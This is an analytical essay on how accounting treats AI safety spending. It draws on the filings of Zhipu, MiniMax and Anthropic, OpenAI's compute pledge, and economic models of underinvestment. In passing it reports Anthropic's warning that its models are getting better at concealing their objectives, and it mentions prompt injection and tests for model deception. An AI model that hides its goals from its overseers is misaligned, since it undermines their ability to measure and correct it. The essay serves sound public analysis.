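Companies can record data only at cost, as the Ministry of Finance and three other government departments confirmed in a notice at the end of 2025. A safety dataset that cost 120 to make therefore enters the accounts at no more than 120, even if the company believes a rival would pay ten times as much. This limits exaggeration, but managers still decide which costs belong to the dataset and how long it will last. Chen Haochuan, who works for a Chinese credit rating company, told Guo and Jiang that lax enforcement could lead to inflated assets or inadequate disclosure. He was talking about financial companies' data, but safety data would be at least as hard to value because it has few buyers.

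Access to credit may explain part of the interest in these rules. By the end of March 2025, Tu and colleagues had found 330 unlisted companies that recorded data on their balance sheets, 275 of them owned by local governments. Companies in this group had raised RMB 1.42 billion through means such as bank credit and contributing data in exchange for shares. Local policy supports this. *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes how Beijing has built services that help companies register their data and then borrow against it. Wanting a loan gives a company a reason to show data on its balance sheet, but a well-funded AI developer lacks that reason.

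### What Zhipu and MiniMax record

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large AI models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They prepare their group accounts under international standards, so IAS 38, not China's data provisions, governs how those accounts treat data and development costs.

MiniMax's accounting policy would allow it to capitalize development costs. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) restates the criteria of IAS 38 almost word for word. But the balance sheet in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) has no line for intangible assets, either at the end of June or at the end of 2025. The company expensed $296.9 million of research and development in those six months, more than double the figure a year earlier. It attributes the increase mainly to cloud computing for training.

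Zhipu's reported intangible assets are small relative to its research and development spending. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* shows RMB 3,180 million of research and development expensed in 2025 and RMB 51 million of intangible assets at year-end. The announcement does not break down the RMB 51 million, which could consist entirely of purchased software or patents. Even if all of it were capitalized development, it would equal only 1.6% of that year's research and development expense.

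| | Zhipu, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 724 million | $117 million |
| Research and development expense | RMB 3,180 million | $297 million |
| Intangible assets at the end of the period | RMB 51 million | No line |
| Goodwill at the end of the period | RMB 39 million | No line |

Neither company explains why it capitalizes so little. One likely reason is that, as under US rules, proof of feasibility comes only after most of the money is spent. Doubt about future profits may be another, at least for MiniMax. According to its tax note, the company doesn't record the future tax savings from its past losses as an asset, because it doesn't consider it probable that its loss-making subsidiaries will earn enough taxable profit to use them. MiniMax could still capitalize a tool, since a tool can bring in revenue even if the company loses money overall, but an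 auditor would probably ask why management is more confident about the tool than about the business.

Zhipu makes safety sound more like an investment in its descriptions than in its accounts. In its results for the first half of 2026, it wrote that safety is "not merely a compliance cost" and can be "a verifiable public good". It reported that testing with outside security teams, which began with the launch of its GLM-5.2 model, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines. Zhipu submits the vulnerabilities to national databases and publishes a record of those that the software's makers have fixed.

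Most of this would fail the tests for an asset. Finding flaws in other people's software helps everyone who uses it, and a company normally can't record an asset if it doesn't control the benefits. Zhipu argues that outside confirmation of its findings helps business customers decide whether to adopt its models, but a reputation developed in-house can't go on the balance sheet either. The company also uses new examples of attempts to get around its safeguards to strengthen the system that reviews requests. It would probably have to expense this work, which is closer to maintaining a tool than creating one. The code-checking feature it is adding to ZCode, its programming product, is more likely to qualify because it is a new function with identifiable users.

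### Buying a company that makes safety tools

A company can also obtain safety tools by buying the business that made them. US and international rules are similar here, and both let the buyer record much more as assets than US rules allow for in-house work. In a purchase price allocation, the buyer identifies everything it has acquired and records each item at fair value, the price it would fetch in an orderly sale. This includes items that weren't on the seller's balance sheet.

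The buyer records finished software under a heading usually called developed technology and amortizes it over its expected life. Customer relationships and brand names are separate intangible assets. Unfinished projects are in-process research and development, which the buyer records separately from goodwill, as the IFRS Foundation explains in the background material to IAS 38. The buyer doesn't amortize an unfinished project until it ends, then either amortizes it as a finished product or writes it off. Any further spending on the project follows the ordinary rules for in-house work.

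Goodwill is what remains of the price after the buyer has valued everything else. It includes the value of the acquired staff, which accounting rules don't let the buyer record as a separate asset. Listed companies don't amortize goodwill under US or international rules, but they must test it for impairment at least once a year.

Suppose a small firm has spent 30 writing a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and has expensed all of it. A larger company buys the firm for 200. To value the filter, the buyer could estimate the royalty it would have to pay if someone else owned it. If the filter supports revenue of 100 a year and a fair royalty is 15%, owning it saves 15 a year. Over five years, at a discount rate of 15%, the saving is worth:

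15 × (1 − 1.15⁻⁵) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 50

The buyer therefore records the filter at 50, although it stood at zero in the seller's accounts. With illustrative values for the other items, and ignoring tax, the allocation might look like this:

| Item | Filter lasts five years | Filter lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and other net tangible assets | 10 | 10 |
| Developed technology | 50 | 24 |
| Customer relationships | 15 | 15 |
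| In-process research | 10 | 10 |
| Goodwill | 115 | 141 |
| Price paid | 200 | 200 |

Two years may be the more realistic life for the filter, because attackers keep finding ways around filters. In the two-year column, the shorter life reduces the filter's value from 50 to 24 and moves the other 26 into goodwill. The buyer amortizes 12 a year instead of 10, but it charges a total of 24 instead of 50, unless it later has to write down the goodwill. A buyer that is candid about how quickly a safety tool goes out of date can therefore report higher profits in the long run.

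This method suits software that earns revenue. But an AI developer might buy a small firm for an evaluation platform that it will use only internally. The platform would have no customers and no obvious royalty, so a valuer would probably estimate the cost of rebuilding it. If the developer mainly wanted the firm's researchers, most of the price would be recorded as goodwill, and the accounts would show little about the safety tools.

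Security companies' recent deals for AI security firms are the nearest real examples. In 2025, F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. CalypsoAI tests models by attacking them and filters their inputs and outputs. Protect AI scans model files for hidden malicious code, among other things. Lakera is best known for blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

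The prices of these businesses are an imperfect guide to the value of safety tooling, because their customers mostly pay for protection against attackers who want to steal data or take over a system. Some of the same software can stop a model from giving dangerous advice, and testers attack a model in much the same way for either purpose. But few companies would pay for a test of whether a model deceives its developers or could help someone make a biological weapon, so a security firm's price is weak evidence of what such tests are worth.

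A purchase price allocation would not isolate the safety share either. Accounting rules require buyers to disclose the amount for each main class of asset, such as developed technology and customer relationships, but there is no class for safety. Buyers can also combine the figures for several deals if each is too small to matter on its own. Even if a buyer's annual report gave the full amount for developed technology, a reader would have to guess how much of it was for software that prevents harm to people rather than theft.

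### How far companies use their discretion

The Chinese figures suggest that companies rarely use their freedom to record more. *上市公司2025年年度财务报告会计监管报告* (2026), a review by China's securities regulator, the CSRC, counts 5,517 listed companies that published annual accounts for 2025. The 134 companies that recorded data make up about 2.4% of them. Many of the others may have no data that qualifies, so this share doesn't show how often eligible companies choose not to record it. Zhipu and MiniMax are stronger evidence, because both spend heavily on developing models and tools but recorded almost nothing.

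Two companies are too few to establish a pattern for AI developers, but their accounts weaken the idea that US rules alone keep safety work off the balance sheet. An American developer that switched to international standards might still expense nearly everything, as these two do.

Discretion also makes accounts harder to compare. IAS 38 has fixed criteria, but managers decide when a project has met them, and Ciferi says reasonable audit partners disagree more about the line between research and development than about any other judgment. The CSRC read a sample of the 2025 accounts and found that some companies had accounted for or disclosed research and development spending incorrectly. Some differences between companies are therefore mistakes, which outsiders can't easily tell from legitimate judgments.

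Such a judgment could have cut MiniMax's reported loss for the first half of 2026 by a fifth. The loss was $358.0 million, but it would have been about $284 million before any amortization if the company had capitalized a quarter of its research and development costs. MiniMax also cites slower growth in research expense than in revenue as evidence of better research efficiency. A rival could report the same slower growth by moving part of its research spending to the balance sheet.

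## What AI companies' accounts show about safety

Zhipu and MiniMax are much smaller than Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 140 times MiniMax's. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, and a week later it added third-quarter results. US law requires a prospectus to describe a company's finances and risks in detail, so outsiders can now see much more of Anthropic's spending, including a good deal about its computing costs, but they can't find out what it spends on safety.

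### Anthropic's costs

Compute is the largest cost. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the investment research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $9.9 billion was in the third quarter, leaving $8.9 billion for the first half.

| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
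| Total operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure, included above | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The split of compute spending between the first two quarters is an estimate based on Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute. The expense covers computing for both customers and research, so it doesn't show the cost of either.

Anthropic's compute expense for the nine months was more than four times the $4.4 billion it reported for the same period a year earlier. If its safety spending has grown as fast, its profit would be among the most affected by whether companies could capitalize that spending.

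R&D World's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* puts the company's research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half. At least $1.7 billion of that must also be counted in compute costs, because the two figures add up to $18.7 billion and total operating expenses in those six months were only $17.0 billion. The $9.74 billion is most likely a total that includes researchers' pay and the computing they use. US rules require companies to disclose total research and development cost, whatever line items they use on the income statement.

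Accounting rules do not require companies to report how much they spend on safety in total. A line for capitalized software would not show this either, because it would combine safety tools with billing systems and all the other software a company writes for its own use.

Anthropic's charitable giving is easier to find than its safety spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Safety work could cost just as much without being listed separately, because it is part of ordinary pay and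 computing costs.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, or about $2.5 billion. The company must therefore have removed about $3.1 billion of costs. Roughly $1.1 billion of that was neither donation matching nor compute, and was probably almost all share-based pay.

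Excluding share-based pay from adjusted profit makes some safety work look cheaper than it is. If a company pays a safety researcher partly in shares, adjusted profit leaves out that part of the cost but still includes the cost of the researcher's computing. Of two safety programmes with the same total cost, the one that spent more on staff would reduce adjusted profit by less.

The cost of an extra safety experiment is also hard to determine. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Once the company has to pay for a chip anyway, moving it from a product experiment to a safety experiment leaves total expenses unchanged. The company gives up the work the chip would otherwise have done, but accounts do not record that loss.

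Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute expense, on short-term capacity that cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. If a safety team had asked for more chips then, the company might have had to rent them at the highest price. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the short-term rentals, so in future more of the cost of safety computing may come from giving up other uses of its chips rather than from extra spending.

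### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated purpose. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not specify how much to spend on safety, so directors could plausibly claim to have met it with a large or small safety budget.

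Anthropic tells investors that its reputation for safety attracts customers. If that's right, some safety spending pays for itself, much as marketing does. Revenue figures can't show how much, because customers may trust a supplier for reasons other than safety. For example, Sacra says Anthropic competes on trust and cites an advertising campaign that promised to keep ads out of Claude.

Anthropic also warns that safety measures could delay its models and let rivals get ahead. Delays matter because recent model versions brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day that quarter, so if a new version would raise revenue by 10%, holding it back for a week of extra testing would forgo about $129 million. That loss wouldn't appear in any expense line, although it could easily exceed the cost of the tests.

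Enforcing rules on customers also costs revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Some of them will have broken commercial terms unrelated to safety, so the safety share is smaller. But giving up the safety-related sales may still be among the largest costs of the company's safety rules.

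Anthropic may soon have to adopt stricter safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties these to more capable models, and one of its triggers is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo reports that the company added a warning in the November amendment that it might meet that definition imminently. Investors can therefore expect new safety requirements, but they have no figure for their cost.

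In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company, so its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is plausible, because the prospectus is meant to sell shares. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic and some existing shareholders offer 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Lawyers also list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that safety could slow growth is weak evidence that managers expect it to.

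Anthropic reports on safety separately in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year. It organises the report by goals rather than costs, and the first goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic also reports that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. As with Zhipu's similar work, most of the benefit goes to others, and the spending is included somewhere in the ordinary accounts.

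### What the 6% figure measures

Anthropic's most specific figure for safety comes from its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, not from its accounts. The company estimated that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety during one week in July. This is not safety's share of all the company's compute, because the total excludes computing for customers.

The numerator is also narrow. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing for safety classifiers.

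News reports disagree about what a second figure in the post, 12%, measures. 凤凰网 reports that safety research takes about 12% of the compute used for research and development done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven work uses 12% of all research compute. The first reading would mean that safety gets twice as large a share of compute in AI-driven research as in Anthropic's research overall, while under the second the figure doesn't measure safety work. 凤凰网's reading fits the context better, since Anthropic was describing how it divides compute between safety and other research.

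The accounts can be used to convert the 6% into a rough dollar amount. If $9.74 billion is the right figure for research and development in the first half of 2026, it must overlap with the $8.9 billion compute expense by at least $1.7 billion. Research computing therefore cost between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion. Six percent of that is about $100 million to $540 million, or 0.6% to 3.2% of operating expenses. The true figure should be well below the top of the range, because serving customers takes a lot of compute.

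This estimate depends on the generous assumptions that one week in July was typical of the six months before it and that an hour of safety computing costs as much as an hour of any other research computing. It also leaves out salaries, classifiers and dual-purpose work, so total safety spending could be several times higher.

Even an accurate percentage could mislead over time, because compute is growing so fast. If a company's research compute grew to 4.3 times its earlier level, as Anthropic's total compute expense did, and its safety compute tripled, safety's share of research compute would fall by about 30%. Critics could cite the falling share to say the company was neglecting safety, the company could reply that it had tripled its effort, and both would be using accurate numbers.

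### OpenAI's accounts and its 20% pledge

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and outsiders know about its 2025 accounts mainly from figures reported in the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $4.3 billion. Like Anthropic's $9.74 billion a year later, this is a total for all research. It sets an upper limit on spending for whatever safety work OpenAI counts as research, but the limit is too high to be useful.

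In 2023, OpenAI pledged to alignment 20% of the compute it had secured by then, not 20% of whatever it would own later. This makes the pledge less generous than it looks next to Anthropic's 6%. If a company's compute triples every year, it has 27 times as much after three years, and 20% of the original amount is only 0.7% of the new total.

OpenAI's compute may have grown at a different rate, but it certainly grew fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that the company used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. The world's supply was also growing, so OpenAI's compute must have grown faster than that supply.

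The team that was supposed to receive the compute lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

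OpenAI's accounts would not have shown that its safety team was short of chips, even if the company had published them in full. Failing to give a team chips creates no liability or expense, and total spending is the same if other teams use the chips instead. The public learned about the shortfall only because people left the company and talked.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

The largest technology companies publish audited accounts every year, but the accounts show even less about AI safety because AI is only part of their business. For 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported research and development expense of $49.3 billion, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Microsoft reported $32.5 billion for the year to June 2025. A safety team that cost $500 million a year would be about 1% of Alphabet's total and could double in size without visibly changing that total.

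Safety spending is hard to identify even when companies break down their results by business. Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", a category outside its main businesses that also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. Meta divides its results between its social apps and its virtual-reality business. Microsoft does its own AI work but also owns a stake in OpenAI, and it reports its share of OpenAI's losses as a single net amount. A dollar that OpenAI spends on safety therefore reduces Microsoft's profit by a fraction of a dollar, but nobody could trace that reduction to safety from the net figure.

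In September 2021, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. Most of this work protected users of its social networks from harmful posts, fake accounts and similar problems, and had little to do with the behaviour of AI models. The announcement shows that companies can compile a safety total when they want to publish one. But Facebook chose what to include and released the number while under public criticism, so the total is of little use for comparison.

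These companies own many of their data centres and capitalize the servers, while Anthropic mostly rents computing capacity and expenses it. The longer an owner expects its servers to last, the lower the annual cost it records. In its annual report for 2024, Meta extended its estimate to five and a half years and expected the change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. This lowered the recorded cost of running a safety experiment on those servers, although the experiment used just as many chips.

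SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so its accounts combine AI safety work with rockets and satellite internet. They are more informative about Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to provide Anthropic with cloud services for $1.25 billion a month to May 2029. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, its payments to SpaceX equalled 38% of its compute expense.

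Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, are harder to identify in the suppliers' accounts because each supplier includes them in a larger total. In any case, a supplier's accounts can show only how much capacity it sold. SpaceX, for example, records the same revenue whether Anthropic uses a chip to test a model for dangerous abilities or to write marketing copy.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

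A single company could truthfully publish very different safety percentages. Suppose it spends 1,000 on compute, half on research and half on serving customers. Of the research compute, 30 goes to safety research and 100 to work that improves both safety and capabilities. Of the compute for customers, 40 runs safety classifiers. The company also pays its researchers 300, including 60 for the safety team.

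| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research compute | All compute | 3% |
| Safety research compute | Research compute | 6% |
| Safety research compute and classifiers | All compute | 7% |
| Safety research compute and safety staff | Research compute and staff | 11% |
| Safety research compute and dual-purpose compute | Research compute | 26% |

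Anthropic's 6% uses the second method. Another company that published 11% by the fourth method might be spending exactly the same amounts. OpenAI's 20% doesn't fit any row, because its denominator was a stock of compute at a past date.

Measuring safety effort by compute also favours safety work that uses more of it. Westover and Sheffield would treat activities that need little computing as negligible when limiting capabilities research, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI progress. Applied to safety work, the same approach would leave out a team that reads transcripts, plans responses to accidents or negotiates with outside testers. A company could raise its measured safety effort by replacing these people with AI agents, even if the work got worse.

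The figures also differ in how far an outsider has checked them:

| Figure | What it covers | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $9.74 billion of research and development, first half of 2026 | All research | Not audited |
| Anthropic, $9.9 billion of compute, third quarter of 2026 | Research and customers | Not audited |
| Anthropic, 6% of research compute | Safety research, one week | Company estimate |
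| OpenAI, $6.7 billion of research and development, first half of 2025 | All research | Press report |
| OpenAI, 20% of compute | Alignment, over four years | A pledge, which press reports say it did not keep |
| Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, yearly research and development | All research, including work unrelated to AI | Audited |

In general, the closer a figure comes to measuring safety, the less outsiders have checked it. Anthropic's full-year accounts in the prospectus had to pass an audit, but its 2026 figures come from interim statements that did not. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic acknowledges of the 6% figure that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification.

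Verification would be difficult even with full access to the records. Larsen and Dean propose that a company log the chip time, chip type, user and model for every job, then weight the hours to account for differences in chip speed. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check their example of a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. But if the error is in percentage points, it would be as large as the share that Anthropic reports for safety.

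## Why managers might cut spending that lowers reported profit

A company pays the same cash for a safety dataset whether it expenses or capitalizes the cost. Taxes aside, the accounting can therefore affect its decision only if someone reacts to reported profit. Economists disagree about whether rational investors would react in a way that leads managers to cut useful spending.

### The case that the treatment is irrelevant

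Investors know that US companies expense most research. They can add the spending back to profit, estimate what it will earn and value the shares accordingly. Suppose a manager cancels a safety dataset that costs 120 and would have prevented 150 in losses from departing customers and legal claims. Reported profit this year is 120 higher than if the manager had bought the dataset, but the company is worth 30 less, and investors who understand this will pay less for its shares. A manager who wants a high share price should therefore buy the dataset, regardless of how the accounts record it.

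According to *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), the economist Michael Jensen accepted that managers sometimes raise current profit at the company's expense. He blamed pay based on accounting profit, and managers who misunderstand what determines share prices. If he was right, managers who cared more about the share price would make better decisions, but Stein argues that they could make worse ones.

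### Underinvestment when nobody is fooled

Jensen's argument works only if investors can tell what the manager cancelled, and in Stein's model they can't. Each year's profit depends partly on the lasting strength of the business and partly on luck, and nobody can separate the two, so when profit is high this year, rational investors expect somewhat higher profit in future. But the manager can also raise this year's profit by skipping worthwhile investments, and outsiders can't see how much of the profit came from that.

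Investors in the model work out how much a manager in this position will cut, and they allow for it when they value the shares. The manager still has to make the cuts, because if he invested fully, profit would fall short of what investors expected and they would conclude that the business was weaker. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers invested fully and investors trusted them to, but a manager whom investors trusted could gain by cutting.

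The pressure to cut this spending is stronger when investors base their forecasts more on current profit, and when managers care more about today's share price. Managers may care because they plan to sell their own shares, because the company needs to issue new ones, or because a low price could attract a takeover.

Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which Jensen took as evidence that managers have no reason to underinvest. Stein disagrees, because prices would also rise if managers were underinvesting. They would approve only projects with unusually high returns, so each announcement would be especially good news for investors. A rise in an AI company's share price after it announced a safety programme therefore wouldn't prove that it was spending enough.

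Stein also describes an accounting change at Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker. From 1980 a subsidiary invested in young technology firms, and Analog recorded the stakes at cost, which normally kept the firms' losses out of its profit. In 1985 a new accounting standard required Analog to include those losses. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research spending kept growing. The timing fits the theory, but the subsidiary may have invested less because it found fewer attractive firms.

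### A simplified version of the model

Let i be safety spending that investors can't see, and let R(i) be what that spending eventually earns the company, for example by keeping customers and avoiding accidents. The company should keep spending until the last dollar earns one dollar back, which is the point where R′(i) = 1.

The manager gives a weight of α to the current share price and 1 − α to the company's long-run value. The share price falls by k for each dollar of lower reported profit. The company capitalizes a share c of the spending, so an extra dollar reduces current profit by 1 − c. The manager stops spending when the long-run gain from another dollar no longer outweighs the fall in the share price:

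(1 − α) × (R′(i) − 1) = αk(1 − c)

Rearranging gives the return that the manager requires on the last dollar:

R′(i) = 1 + αk(1 − c)/(1 − α)

For example, suppose that R(i) = 2A√i, where A measures how productive the spending is and each extra dollar earns less than the one before. Then R′(i) = A/√i, and the efficient amount, where R′(i) = 1, is A². If α = 0.2, k = 1 and c = 0, the manager requires a marginal return of 1 + 0.2/0.8 = 1.25, so spending is (A/1.25)² = 0.64A², or 36% below the efficient level.

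If A is 10, the efficient amount is 100, but the manager spends 64, as investors expect. Raising spending to 100 would increase long-run value by 4, but profit would be 36 below expectations, so the share price would fall by 36. The manager would gain 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and lose 0.2 × 36 = 7.2, a net loss of 4. If investors expected spending of 100 instead, the manager would have a net gain of 4 from cutting it to 64.

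The manager cancels the least profitable items, so the company loses only 4 of a possible net gain of 100 and shareholders would have little reason to complain. People outside the company could lose much more, since R(i) leaves out the harm to them that safety spending prevents.

| Weight on current price (α) | Price response (k) | Share capitalized (c) | Required return | Spending below efficient level |
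|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.11 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 80% |

The 36% is an illustration based on assumed values, not an estimate for any real company. The result is very sensitive to k, the price response. In Stein's model, k equals the weight that investors give current profit in their forecasts, divided by the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, a weight of 0.1 gives a k of 1, and a weight of 0.5 gives a k of 5.

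Capitalization would reduce the shortfall by less than the row for c = 1 suggests, because amortization starts immediately. A dataset that costs 120 and lasts three years still reduces first-year profit by 40, so c is effectively two-thirds and the shortfall is 15%. If US rules let a company capitalize only a tenth of its safety spending, the shortfall would be at least 33%.

### Disclosure as an alternative

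Now suppose the company publishes i and investors believe the figure. They can add the spending back to profit, so a larger safety budget no longer looks like a weaker business. If they can also judge what the spending will earn, an extra dollar changes the share price by its true effect on value, R′(i) − 1. The manager's condition becomes:

(1 − α) × (R′(i) − 1) + α × (R′(i) − 1) = 0

This gives R′(i) = 1 whatever the value of α. Credible disclosure therefore removes the distortion completely, even if the company expenses every dollar.

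But investors need to know more than the amount spent. If they see that the company spent a dollar on safety and assume that dollar will earn nothing, the share price falls by a dollar. This is equivalent to k = 1 in the first calculation, so spending is again 36% too low.

In *Should Intangibles Be Measured*, Kanodia, Sapra and Venugopalan (2004) modelled what happens when a company reports intangible investment separately from operating expenses. Separate reporting changes what investors infer, which changes share prices and then the investments themselves. In the model, it helps only if the measure is precise enough. For the same reason, they argue, a statistical link between an accounting figure and share prices can't settle whether companies should report that figure.

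Investors may well struggle to identify safety spending reliably, because much of it also serves another purpose and the total depends on how the company counts. If investors added back to profit whatever the company called safety spending, managers could make the business look stronger by relabelling ordinary costs. Investors who expected this might ignore the label, and then a company that reported honestly would get no credit.

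Disclosure may not prevent a cut that managers want investors to see. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) describes a company whose value has fallen and whose managers alone know whether the trouble will last. Managers who expect it to be temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is financially strong. Companies with strong fundamentals don't need to send this signal. On this theory, an AI company with booming demand could leave its safety budget alone while a rival with a temporary problem cut its own.

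### Rewarding revenue when safety is hard to measure

Managers face a related problem, because revenue is much easier to measure than safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their attention among several tasks. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores may concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid for each item they make may take poor care of the machines.

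When tasks compete for an employee's attention, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for the tasks that compete with it. A fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work very well.

Suppose a product manager whose bonus depends on revenue must decide whether to delay a model for two more weeks of testing. The quarter's figures will include the lost sales but not the benefit of any accident the testing prevents. Safety may also become harder to measure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

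Capitalizing the cost of the tests wouldn't change this manager's decision, because the bonus depends on revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose redesigning jobs. The company can give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone whose pay depends less on results. It can also replace rewards with rules, such as a ban on releasing a model before it passes certain evaluations. Separating the jobs isn't enough if the safety team depends on other managers for chips, as OpenAI's alignment team reportedly did.

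### How well the theory fits AI companies

#### What investors can see

US companies publish their total research spending, which weakens part of Stein's argument. If a company cuts safety research to raise profit, its research total falls too, and investors may notice. But when research budgets are growing several-fold a year, a cut may only look like slightly slower growth. Safety costs outside research, such as monitoring and reviewers' pay, are even harder to distinguish from ordinary operating costs, so Stein's argument applies to them more strongly.

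#### Tolerance for losses

Investors in fast-growing AI companies now care more about future profits than current ones. Anthropic reported an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, yet its November share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened the next day 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If current profit is a poor guide to the company's future, k is small and so is the distortion.

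Stein expected start-ups to face less pressure for this reason, but he also repeats a money manager's joke that analysts ignore a start-up's earnings "until they turn positive". Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and publishes an adjusted profit for investors to follow, so it may lose this protection.

Investors also react to growth. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on early reports of its third-quarter results, which showed revenue up 45% in three months. The reports included a profit margin too, so growth may not explain the whole fall. If investors focus on growth, managers have more reason to avoid safety measures that delay a model or turn away customers than to cut those that only cost money, and capitalizing safety spending would not change that incentive.

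#### The need to raise money

A company with plenty of cash can ignore a temporary fall in its share price. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. It then raised roughly $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Its spending commitments of about $895 billion are more than four times the two sums combined. Revenue may cover the difference, but if it grows more slowly than expected, the company could need new investors just when its share price is low.

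Private companies face this pressure too, because they also sell shares to investors, but they have no daily share price and don't have to publish quarterly reports. When OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, it said some of its plans, which it didn't specify, were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

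#### Founder control

Anthropic's founders have little reason to fear a takeover. According to its prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

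This weakens Stein's argument considerably, but founders can still care about the share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. If they or the charities plan to sell soon, today's price affects how much the charities receive. Employees paid partly in shares also care about the price, and the company has to keep them.

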